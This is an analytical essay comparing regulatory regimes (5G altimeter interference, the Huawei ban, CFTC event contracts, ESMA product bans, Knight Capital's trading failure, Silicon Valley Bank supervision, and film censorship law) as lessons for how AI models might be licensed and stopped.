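AT&T and Verizon planned to launch on 5 December 2021 but postponed by a month after the FAA warned in early November of possible interference. In December the FAA issued a directive (Federal Register, 2021), relying on the RTCA report, that barred pilots from landings and other manoeuvres that need a radio altimeter wherever the FAA gave notice of 5G interference. On New Year's Eve the transport secretary and the head of the FAA asked for another delay. The carriers refused, then agreed a day later to wait until 19 January and to keep transmitters near 50 airports switched off or restricted for six months. On the eve of the launch they agreed to hold back more transmitters near runways. Several foreign airlines cancelled flights anyway, and *FCC Clears the Way for More 5G* (de Vries, 2026) still associates the dispute with grounded flights.

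The FAA had no authority over the wireless carriers. The FCC did, but it had already ruled that its limits were sufficient. The FAA could, however, stop aircraft from landing in fog, and no wireless carrier wanted the blame for that. The FAA therefore directed its formal order at the airlines, although they had changed nothing, while the wireless carriers changed their behaviour by agreement. Wu defended informal pressure for situations much like this one, where the technology is new and the facts are disputed.

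It worked as a stopgap. The two sides settled the terms in days, and most of the network launched in January 2022. The carriers argued that the stopgap had never been necessary, because about 40 countries already ran 5G in similar frequencies without trouble. The FAA replied that many of those countries used lower power or, like France, protected the areas around airports. The United States then adopted protections too, so we can't tell from the lack of trouble afterwards which side was right.

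The agreements were meant to last until airlines had fitted filters or new altimeters, which the FAA required of airliners by mid-2023. The carriers then extended their commitments to 2028. In July 2026 the FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98-4.2 GHz)* (2026) still described 5G in the original band as subject to "temporary, voluntary commitments", and the FCC made the main limit on leakage a rule only then. Since 2023 the carriers had voluntarily kept leakage into the altimeter band to −48 decibels, about 3,000 times less power than the −13 allowed under the 2020 rules. The new limit of −46 is slightly looser than the voluntary one, but it binds every licensee. This case fits Cortez's warning that informal stopgaps can outlive their purpose, although this stopgap did eventually become law.

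The same order opens another stretch of the C-band, up to 4.14 GHz, and treats altimeters very differently from the 2020 one.

| | 2020 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between 5G and altimeters | 220 megahertz | 60 megahertz |
| Limit on leakage into the altimeter band (decibels, relative to a milliwatt per megahertz) | −13 | −46, now for both parts of the band |
| Antenna height | No special limit | 450 feet in the new part |
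| Start of service | Once satellites have moved | Also after the FAA's first deadline for new altimeters |
| Help with the cost of altimeters | None | Rebates from the new licensees |

The gap is much smaller because the FCC now counts on better altimeters. The FCC matched the deadline for satellites to move to the FAA's first deadline for new altimeters, and service in the largest markets may begin the next day, 31 December 2030. The aviation and wireless industries agreed on the height limit, which is roughly the kind of consensus the FCC had hoped its voluntary group would produce in 2020. A committee of US and European standards bodies has drafted a standard for the new altimeters and is testing it on prototypes, according to a paper at ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

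Replacing altimeters will still be expensive. Vertical Aviation International's *Joint Reply Comments* (2026), a filing from a helicopter association and others, counts about 58,500 altimeters on some 40,800 aircraft and estimates the cost at $4.49 billion to just over $7 billion, or roughly $110,000 to $170,000 per aircraft. The filers ask for a "one-and-done" replacement, which is understandable because the industry had fitted filters only three years earlier. They also expect work on airliners to last until 2032, more than a year after the new service may start. The association has since written that the FCC's timetable is meant to let the upgrades finish before the service starts. It may have become more optimistic, or it may be counting on the FAA's later deadlines.

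Even the high estimate is less than a tenth of what carriers bid for the first part of the band. Money was available in 2020, and the FCC was already requiring the new licensees to pay to move the satellite services. It made no such arrangement for aircraft because it had decided they didn't need one.

### Huawei: ten years of inspection, then removal

The C-band dispute began with an approval that missed something, but the British case involved no approval. BT, the country's largest telecoms company, chose the Chinese manufacturer Huawei as a supplier in 2005. Operators under the general authorisation picked their own equipment, so no procedure required the government to take a position. BT had told officials of Huawei's interest in 2003, but Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found in 2013 that the officials did not inform ministers until 2006, after BT had signed the contract.

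The government settled for inspecting Huawei's equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearance searched its products for weaknesses. Huawei paid for the centre, British intelligence supervised its technical work, and from 2014 an oversight board with a government majority reported on it every year. Inspectors had access to Huawei's source code, the human-readable form of its software. Most buyers of network equipment get much less access.

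For several years the board was satisfied, but in 2018 it wrote that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control. In 2019 it repeated the finding and reported no material progress. One basic problem was that inspectors could not reliably reproduce the machine code that the equipment ran from the source code they had read. They therefore could not be sure that the software they had read was the software in use. Abraham and Bucknall describe much the same problem with AI models. The inspectors also found poor engineering, such as a product that contained 70 full copies of a common encryption library in four different versions, some of them old and with known flaws. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

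The centre succeeded in finding problems, but the board could only advise, and its findings did not trigger any action. Huawei promised a programme of improvements that would take years. Meanwhile, two of the largest mobile operators, EE and Vodafone, launched 5G in 2019 with Huawei radio equipment, which increased the amount a ban would have to remove even as the level of official assurance fell.

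In January 2020 the government decided to keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of the networks and to cap its share of the rest at 35%. In May the United States tightened its export controls so that Huawei could no longer rely on chips made with American technology. The Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and that the Centre could no longer vouch for those products. On 14 July the government reversed its policy. Operators were to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

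It is hard to say whether this was a wrongful stop. Critics, including Huawei, saw American pressure behind it, and the government produced no evidence that anyone had used the equipment for spying. But the government feared that a hostile state could disrupt or tap the national network in a crisis, and waiting for evidence of that would mean acting too late. The official reason was also sound on its own terms, because the ten years of inspection had covered products with a known design, and the American rule meant that future products would be designed differently.

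The ban had no specific legal force at first, but operators began to comply because the government had announced it and promised a law. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets a minister designate a supplier and direct operators to limit, stop using or remove its equipment, if this is necessary for national security and the burden is proportionate. The minister must consult those affected where practicable, and an operator that disobeys risks a fine of up to a tenth of its turnover. The government issued its directions to 35 operators in October 2022, 27 months after the announcement. It kept the 2027 deadline for 5G but gave operators until the end of 2023, 11 months longer than planned, to remove Huawei equipment from their core networks, because some had warned that moving too fast could cause failures.

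Here too, therefore, informal pressure was used until a legal order was in place. It had an advantage over the American agreements because everyone knew which law was coming. An operator that ignored the announcement would have bought equipment it would soon have to scrap.

### Why the bill grows

Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, told the House of Commons in July 2020 that the January restrictions would delay 5G by a year and cost up to £1 billion. The ban on new purchases would add another year and up to £500 million, and removal by 2027 would add hundreds of millions more. In total, he expected a delay of two to three years and costs of up to £2 billion.

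Those figures rise with the strictness of the policy, so they don't by themselves show that costs rise with the amount of equipment installed. A comparison between two operators that faced the same rule is better evidence. BT, whose mobile arm EE used Huawei at most of its sites, estimated that the January cap alone would cost it £500 million over five years. O2, a rival of similar size that had bought nearly all its radio equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, had very little to remove.

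A simple formula separates the causes. Suppose an operator has N units of equipment that each cost c and last L years, and each has r years of life left. If the government orders removal within D years, and r is larger than D, the operator loses equipment worth about

N × c × (r − D) / L.

If new equipment lasts ten years, a seven-year deadline for removing it wastes 30% of the purchase price, and a three-year deadline wastes 70%. The loss doubles if the operator installs twice as much equipment before the government decides. A unit with five years left costs nothing extra under the seven-year deadline, because the operator would have replaced it by then anyway. The longer deadline therefore saves a lot of money, but for those seven years the operator keeps using equipment that the government considers a risk.

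The formula leaves out the problems that worried operators most. Engineers have to replace a mobile network while people are using it. BT's chief executive said in 2020 that the company would ideally want seven years to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G network and could probably do it in five, but that a faster removal might cut off customers. Much of the early 5G equipment worked only on top of 4G equipment from the same maker, so operators often had to replace Huawei's 4G equipment too, although the government had not ordered its removal. Withdrawing a product that other things depend on therefore costs more than the product's price suggests.

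In the American case, the costly installed equipment belonged to aircraft operators rather than telecoms carriers. Carriers could reduce a transmitter's power in an afternoon, but replacing the altimeters on tens of thousands of aircraft would take years. A regulator that considered only how easily it could withdraw the new product would have missed the difficulty of replacing the existing equipment it affected.

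The European Union is proposing to add a removal power to its own notify-and-start system. Under a proposed revision of its cybersecurity law, operators would have to phase out parts from designated high-risk suppliers in key areas of their networks or face fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm summary A&O Shearman's *Digital Networks Act and CSA 2.0*. The European Commission's telecoms proposal would make compliance a condition of the general authorisation. If an operator still refused after the cybersecurity authority had exhausted its remedies, the telecoms regulator would have to withdraw the operator's right to operate at that authority's request. Operators could still enter the market without prior approval, but they would know before buying equipment that some suppliers might be barred. Where networks are already full of such equipment, the proposal comes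 after installation, as the British ban did.

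## Financial supervision: product bans, runaway trading software and Silicon Valley Bank

Futures exchanges in the United States run markets in contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. For a quarter of a century the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises the exchanges, had to approve new contracts before anyone could trade them. In 2000 Congress let the exchanges certify most contracts themselves, a version of notify-and-start that came two years before Europe's telecoms operators got theirs.

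### Listing a contract on one day's notice

An exchange can now list a contract by declaring that the contract complies with the law and the CFTC's regulations. The CFTC must receive this declaration at least one business day before trading starts, according to the *2026 Membership Book* (2026), a legal compilation. If the CFTC doesn't respond, that doesn't count as approval, and it can review the contract later. An exchange that wants more certainty can still ask for prior approval.

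The CFTC's general power to stay a listing is narrow. The commissioners can use it while they pursue an exchange for a false certification, or while they consider changing the contract's terms, and they can't delegate the decision to staff. (Some accounts describe a ten-day window for a stay before any new contract can trade, but the CFTC's regulations apply that window to changes in an exchange's rules.)

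A second power covers event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 if a team wins and trades at 60 cents implies a 60% chance of a win. In 2010 Congress allowed the CFTC to prohibit event contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A review lasts 90 days, during which the CFTC asks the exchange to suspend trading, though the exchange may refuse.

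The CFTC has seldom used this power. The history in a CFTC proposal (2026) includes a 2012 prohibition of contracts on the exchange Nadex and a 2023 prohibition of contracts that the exchange Kalshi wanted to offer on which party would control Congress. The Kalshi case was slow. The CFTC had first opened a review of such contracts in August 2022 and asked Kalshi to suspend them, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe. A federal judge overturned the 2023 prohibition in September 2024, ruling that elections are not gaming, and the CFTC later dropped its appeal.

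Kalshi and its rivals then moved into sports. In December 2025, sports contracts reached about $6 billion in volume across 1.55 million customer accounts, according to CFTC figures reported in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026). The market had clearly outgrown a review process that handled a few contracts in a decade, although trading volume does not measure losses.

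This risk had been foreseen, since Congress had put gaming on its list 15 years earlier and a contract on a football match looks a lot like a bet. But the CFTC changed its view of its own power. In May 2024 it proposed to ban every event contract in the listed categories. Under a new chairman, Michael Selig, it withdrew that proposal in February 2026, and on 4 December it adopted a rule that requires two steps before it can prohibit a contract. It must first decide whether the outcome that settles the contract is itself part of a listed activity. If so, it must then find that the contract is against the public interest.

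Consumer protection came late. The CFTC adopted permanent reporting rules for certain event contracts in November 2026 (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). It did not propose limits on advertising, trading bonuses and credit-card funding until 3 December, when the market already had more than a million customers and several large companies with a stake in the rules.

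The certifications have also become less informative. In July 2026 CFTC staff warned exchanges against combining many possible contracts in a single template, because staff could not tell whether the exchange had analysed each one properly, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026). Self-certification saves the regulator from deciding on every product, but the power to intervene is of little use unless somebody reads the certificates.

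State gambling regulators have tried to intervene instead. They sent the exchanges cease-and-desist orders and fought them in court, because the exchanges were offering something close to sports betting without state licences. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reported that in October 2026 the CFTC proposed to write into its rules that it alone has authority over these contracts. If the courts accept that, the state regulators, who most want to stop the contracts, will have to leave the decision to the CFTC, which mostly doesn't want to stop them.

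### Europe's temporary bans

European regulators took the opposite approach to a very similar product. A binary option also pays a fixed sum or nothing, usually depending on whether a currency or share price reaches some level, in some cases within minutes. European investment firms need a licence, but generally not approval for each product they sell. In January 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) gained the power to temporarily ban or restrict products that raised serious concerns about investor protection or threatened the markets. ESMA can use this power as a precaution, before anyone has sold the product.

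ESMA took less than three months to agree on its first measures. It banned the sale of binary options to retail clients (investors without professional status) and restricted contracts for difference (CFDs). A CFD is a bet on a price change in which the customer deposits only part of the bet's value. With leverage of 30:1, a €1,000 deposit controls a €30,000 position, so a 3.33% move against the customer wipes out the deposit. Some firms had offered leverage of 500:1, at which a 0.2% move wiped it out.

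ESMA's *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018) gives the loss data behind the decision. Studies by national regulators had found that between 74% and 89% of retail CFD accounts lost money, with average losses per investor from €1,600 to €29,000. The ranges are wide because the studies covered different countries. Such figures can only come from real accounts, because losses depend on how customers trade and how firms sell to them. France's regulator had published its study in 2014, almost four years before the limits for the whole European Union.

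The limits varied with how much the underlying price tends to move. A firm also had to start closing a customer's positions once the money in the account fell below half the required deposit. The last column assumes a customer with one position and only the minimum deposit.

| Underlying asset | Maximum leverage | Minimum deposit | Adverse move that triggers closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | 3.33% | 1.67% |
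| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | 10% | 5% |
| Individual shares | 5:1 | 20% | 10% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | 50% | 25% |

Customers could also no longer lose more than the money in their CFD account, firms could not offer bonuses for trading, and each firm had to publish the percentage of its retail accounts that lost money.

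ESMA restricted CFDs but banned binary options because it thought no limit would make binary options suitable for retail investors. Their expected return is negative by design, so the longer a customer keeps trading, the more likely they are to have lost money overall. Ordinary options can protect an investor against a fall in the value of something they own, but a binary option's fixed payment does this badly. The firm also usually took the other side of the customer's bet while setting the price.

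The last of these objections is weaker for American event contracts, which trade on supervised exchanges, but the others seem to apply fairly well. ESMA's ban also covered exchange-traded binary options, so the two regulators disagree about the product itself as well as who should sell it.

Each measure lasted three months and expired unless ESMA renewed it. Firms had several months' notice before the binary options ban began on 2 July 2018 and the CFD limits on 1 August, so these were not emergency orders. ESMA renewed both three times, and the reviews led to corrections. At the first review, ESMA exempted a small group of binary options that ran for at least 90 days, came with an approved prospectus and left the firm with no stake in the outcome. It also allowed a shorter risk warning, because the original exceeded the character limits on some advertising platforms. A permanent ban would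 have given ESMA less reason to look for such mistakes.

ESMA let its measures expire in July 2019 because national regulators were replacing them with permanent ones, and nearly all had done so by the time of ESMA's review (ESMA, 2020). One industry association had complained that firms could not plan around rules that might expire in three months. ESMA also wanted longer terms. Lawmakers changed the law so that ESMA must review a measure at least every six months and, after two renewals, can renew it for a year at a time.

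The authorised retail market in binary options disappeared. For CFDs, national regulators reported fewer retail accounts than a year earlier, less trading, lower costs for customers and fewer accounts with balances that fell below zero. The share of profitable accounts hardly changed. The limits therefore seem to have made losses smaller but no less common, although comparing two years can't separate the effect of the rules from that of changes in market volatility.

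Some trading also moved outside the limits. More customers asked firms to reclassify them as professionals, who were exempt, and some firms referred customers to companies outside the European Union. Other firms sold similar bets in a different legal form. According to Good Money Guide, Spain's regulator later concluded that the measures had not protected investors well enough and introduced new restrictions on marketing. The regulator still found that roughly 70% to 90% of retail CFD customers lost money.

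### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Customers lost money on CFDs over months and years, which gave regulators time to count the accounts that had lost money, but automated trading can do damage before a regulator learns of the problem. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

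The fault was years old. Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to different trading venues. An old SMARS function, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped the small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anyone had switched it on, but the engineers did not test it again.

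In July 2012 the SEC approved a new trading programme for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange, due to begin on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for it and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. On 27 July it began installing the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure requiring a colleague to check the installation.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted.

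At 9:30 customers' orders for the new programme began to reach the market. Seven servers processed them correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending small orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. Soon after the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an internal account. But that account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new one was coming from.

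Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse, because new orders now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight stopped the orders at about 10:15. By then 212 customer orders had turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

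A second technician or a new test of Power Peg would probably have caught the problem, so the risk could have been found before deployment. But approving SMARS when Knight first installed it would have done little good, because Power Peg presumably worked then. Two later changes made it dangerous. The SEC had approved the stock exchange's programme in advance, but that approval did not cover the software of the brokers that joined.

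### Why the stop has to be inside the firm

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010 and began to apply it in July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or appear mistaken or duplicated. A broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

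Knight's reviews were poor. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed only that fault. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, without noticing that this was different from certifying that it complied.

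Knight's most striking failure was that it had a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not linked that limit to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a working limit would have stopped the orders almost at once.

The SEC also criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally. The market access rule did not mention a "kill switch", a control that cancels a firm's open orders and stops it from sending more. But the law firm WilmerHale concluded in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that brokers should be able to halt a system in this way. Knight paid $12 million in October 2013, more than 14 months after the event, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

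More explicit requirements came later, and Europe went further than the United States. Since January 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function, to test software away from the live market and to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Before a firm releases an algorithm, it must also set limits on matters such as the number of instruments traded, the value of orders and the number of venues. These limits resemble the policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend for AI, which restricts the size of a test until its results are known.

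In the United States, the SEC adopted a rule in 2014 on the testing and resilience of systems run by exchanges and other central institutions, but the rule did not cover ordinary brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, issued guidance in 2015 that recommends kill switches and separate testing. American exchanges had already begun pausing trading in a stock when its price moved too far too fast in June 2010, and they replaced that system with a new one in 2013. Both systems respond to the price of a single stock, and neither disconnects the firm responsible.

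No outside authority could have done much for Knight in the time available. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute on average, so it would have lost millions more during even a short telephone call from the SEC. An exchange can act faster, but it sees only the orders sent to it, and each of Knight's orders could look normal. Heavy traffic from Knight was not surprising either, because at the time it handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Only Knight could compare the 212 orders entering SMARS with the millions leaving it.

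Even people inside the firm were too slow, and one of their repairs increased the damage. A kill function therefore needs an automatic trigger, or at least someone with clear permission to disconnect the system before anyone knows what is wrong. Engineers are reluctant to shut down a business that handles a tenth of the market, but stopping it by mistake would have done fairly little harm here, because many customers could have sent their orders through another broker for an hour. The decision would be harder for a system whose users have no alternative.

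The regulator can still require the limits and the kill function in advance, check that they work, and punish a firm that lacks them. Under the market access rule, the SEC mostly relied on brokers to check their own compliance, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied.

### Silicon Valley Bank and its 31 open findings

Bank examiners can read a bank's confidential records, question its managers and demand changes, so they don't have to rely on a certificate from the company. Anthropic gives outside evaluators access and has compared them to bank examiners. Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a lender to technology companies in California, but it still failed on 10 March 2023.

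SVB's deposits grew rapidly during the technology boom of 2020 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A bond with a duration of six years (duration measures sensitivity to interest rates) loses roughly 6% of its value for each percentage point. Rates rose by more than four points in the year after March 2022. By the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB intended to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, almost as much as its total equity of about $16 billion.

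This mattered because about 94% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. They were expected to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning.

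The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct seven weeks after SVB failed. At the time of its failure, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings (written demands that a bank fix a weakness), about three times the average for similar banks, according to the credit union association CCUL's summary of the review. Examiners had therefore identified many weaknesses but hadn't grasped how serious they were in combination.

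The Federal Reserve had stronger tools. The next step after a finding is usually a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement about what the bank will do. The regulator can then issue formal orders, which it can enforce with fines. In urgent cases, the Federal Reserve can also issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. It did not use any of these formal orders to make SVB fix its interest-rate or liquidity problems.

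Instead it moved slowly through the early steps:

- In November 2021 examiners issued six findings about how SVB managed its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. They continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory.
- In May 2022 they issued three more, which criticised the board, risk management and internal audit.
- In August 2022 they gave SVB's parent company a deficient rating for governance and controls, and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding.
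- In November 2022 they told SVB that its methods for measuring interest-rate risk were unreliable. The bank had broken its own limits on that risk repeatedly since 2017.
- In March 2023 the bank failed before examiners had delivered the memorandum.

Sixteen months passed between the liquidity findings and the bank's failure. Closing the bank took less than a day once the run was under way. As at Knight, there were warning signals, but seeing them did not trigger any automatic action. An examiner could wait without doing anything, but going further required persuading colleagues, gathering evidence and getting a document through several offices.

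Supervisors also had good reason to be cautious, because a formal order is normally public and news of one could have started the run they feared. That argument was strong in early 2023 but much weaker in 2021, when SVB was profitable and could have sold bonds or raised capital without much alarm. If bank supervisors wait for conclusive evidence, their stronger tools may become too dangerous to use.

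### Four explanations for the failure to act

The Federal Reserve's review put the blame first on SVB's managers and board. It also found that supervisors did not appreciate the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and did not do enough to make the bank fix the ones they knew about. SVB roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and its growth moved it to a different supervisory group in early 2021. The new group applied stricter standards but needed time to get to know the bank, just when the bank was changing fastest.

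A more disputed explanation is that Washington had told supervisors to be gentler. According to the review, a change of policy after 2018 had lowered standards and encouraged a less assertive approach. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The banking blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called these the most interesting conclusions but also the most nebulous. Michael Barr, who led the review, favoured stricter supervision and had replaced the official responsible for the earlier policy. The staff's account fits the slow timetable well, but they had an obvious reason to blame instructions from above.

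A 2018 law and the rules that followed it had also exempted banks of SVB's size from some capital and liquidity requirements. The review estimated that, under the older rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Such a shortfall would have forced an earlier discussion of the bank's liquidity. But the older liquidity rule prepared banks for 30 days of stress, and SVB lost a quarter of its deposits in one day. The Federal Reserve thought stricter requirements would have made SVB more resilient but accepted, in a passage quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), that they might not have prevented the failure.

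The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* rejects the emphasis on the 2018 law and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises. Those rises caused the losses on the bonds. But they affected every American bank, and most survived, so they can't explain why Silicon Valley Bank was so exposed or why its examiners did so little about it.

The explanations are compatible, and the review can't show how much each contributed. The main weakness in the case against the lighter rules is that examiners already had the authority to order SVB to hold more cash or reduce its interest-rate risk. More authority would have helped only if someone had been more willing to use it, or if a rule had required action once SVB crossed some threshold.

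Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific's summary of a report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general. The report, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), recommended that supervisors of large banks look at both future risks and relevant financial indicators.

### Supervision since 2023

Officials initially concluded that supervision should be faster and stricter. Barr promised that supervisors would escalate problems sooner, and in July 2023 regulators proposed that more large banks count unrealised losses on some securities when calculating their capital. They had not adopted the proposal when policy changed direction in 2025.

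Michelle Bowman, who replaced Barr as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision in June 2025, thinks examiners spent too much time on procedures and paperwork and too little on the financial risks that cause banks to fail. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles instructing examiners to concentrate on those risks and to reserve formal findings for them. It also planned to cut its supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. Two other federal bank regulators had proposed similar limits on their own findings in October 2025.

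SVB's record gives some support to both views. Most of the examiners' findings dealt with how the bank was run, and a shorter list might have drawn attention to the bonds and the uninsured deposits. But the examiners' main failing was waiting too long to act on what they found, and a higher standard for findings could make them wait longer.

The Federal Reserve also changed its ratings for large banks in November 2025. Previously, a bank with one deficient rating out of three did not count as "well managed", which limited its ability to expand. A bank can now keep that status with one deficient rating, provided it is of the milder kind. SVB's parent had just one such rating in August 2022, so the new system would apparently have counted it as well managed seven months before it collapsed.

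## Internet content: prior censorship, removal orders and TikTok Lite

American governments license banks, drugs and radio transmitters, but they can rarely require a licence to publish. Courts presume that a prior restraint, meaning a ban or approval requirement that applies before publication, violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Punishment after publication is easier to justify, so a newspaper that prints a libel may have to pay damages.

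### A licence to show a film

Cinema was the main exception for decades. Maryland made it an offence to show a film without a licence from its State Board of Censors, which had to refuse films that were obscene or tended, in its judgment, to corrupt morals or incite crime. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the board. The state convicted him, though it conceded that the film would have received a licence.

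In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction but kept to its 1961 holding that requiring films to be submitted in advance was not always unconstitutional. It objected to Maryland's procedure, which set no deadline for the board. If the board refused a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and could not show the film in the meantime, however long that took. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six.

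Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. This doesn't show that the board was always wrong, because exhibitors with weak cases probably didn't appeal. But even those with strong cases often had little reason to appeal, since one film was worth little to one cinema and its distributor could show it in most other states without a licence. A mistaken refusal would therefore usually stand. The Court also doubted that a censor would protect free expression as well as a judge would, because "the censor's business is to censor".

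It allowed advance submission only with these safeguards:

- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court's final ruling must be as brief as sound judicial procedure allows.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court pointed to New York's procedure against obscene books as a model, in which a judge had to rule within two days of the end of the hearing. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to Chicago's film ordinance and struck it down. Chicago's rules promised a hearing within five days of the defendant's answer but no prompt decision. Licensing could survive with the safeguards in place, as it did in Maryland, which rewrote its law and kept its board until 1981.

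After 1965, a film censor had to issue a licence or start a lawsuit within a few days or weeks. Unlike the FDA, it could not block a release by doing nothing. This is close to a standing power to intervene, except that the censor uses it just before release.

### Whether a licence for AI models would pass

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, ask how these rules would apply to a law that required approval before a developer released a model's weights or sold access to the model. They favour requiring approval and think such a law could survive in court. If models count as speech, the law would be an administrative prior restraint, which they say would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

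The last of these looks the hardest to combine with drug-style approval, or with Malgieri and Pasquale's plan to put the burden of proof on developers. When the evidence is uncertain, drug law blocks release and the Freedman safeguards allow it. A law could still require developers to hand over test results and require the regulator to justify a refusal to a judge. But if a risk appears only after deployment, the regulator would have no test result to show the judge, so it would usually lose.

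Prior review need not delay a release for long. The Supreme Court accepted that industries may need different time limits, and noted that cinemas schedule films well ahead and could submit them early. A regulator that followed a model through training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, could presumably decide soon after training ended. Mark and Scher are less optimistic about rulemaking, because US agencies may be unable to write and revise rules as fast as AI changes.

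This matters only if a model is speech. Mark and Scher argue that weights probably are not, citing a 1990s dispute over an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author, Daniel Bernstein, needed an export licence to publish it and sued. The courts treated his source code, which other researchers could read, as expression. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher consider weights more like object code because they are numbers that instruct a computer and that nobody discusses one by one. People do write, read and teach the algorithms used for training, so the First Amendment probably protects those.

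One objection is that a language model exists to produce language, whereas a skyscraper does not, even though its plans are partly expressive. American law protects listeners as well as speakers, and Mark and Scher accept that text a person creates with a model is probably that person's protected speech. So even if a developer lost the argument about weights, its users might still win one about what they could no longer write. The Snuffle ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled how far software counts as speech.

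If the First Amendment does apply, how strictly a court would review mandatory tests depends largely on what they look for. A test for scheming or power-seeking concerns conduct, and a court might treat it as content-neutral. The government would then need only an important interest and a reasonable fit, and it might not have to provide the Freedman safeguards. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon concerns the subject of the text. A rule requiring it would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that few laws meet.

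Mark and Scher think a rule against weapons instructions could meet it. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. Their argument is fairly convincing for a short list of specific dangers, but much weaker for a broad standard such as "benefit to society", which would give officials the kind of discretion that Maryland's censors had.

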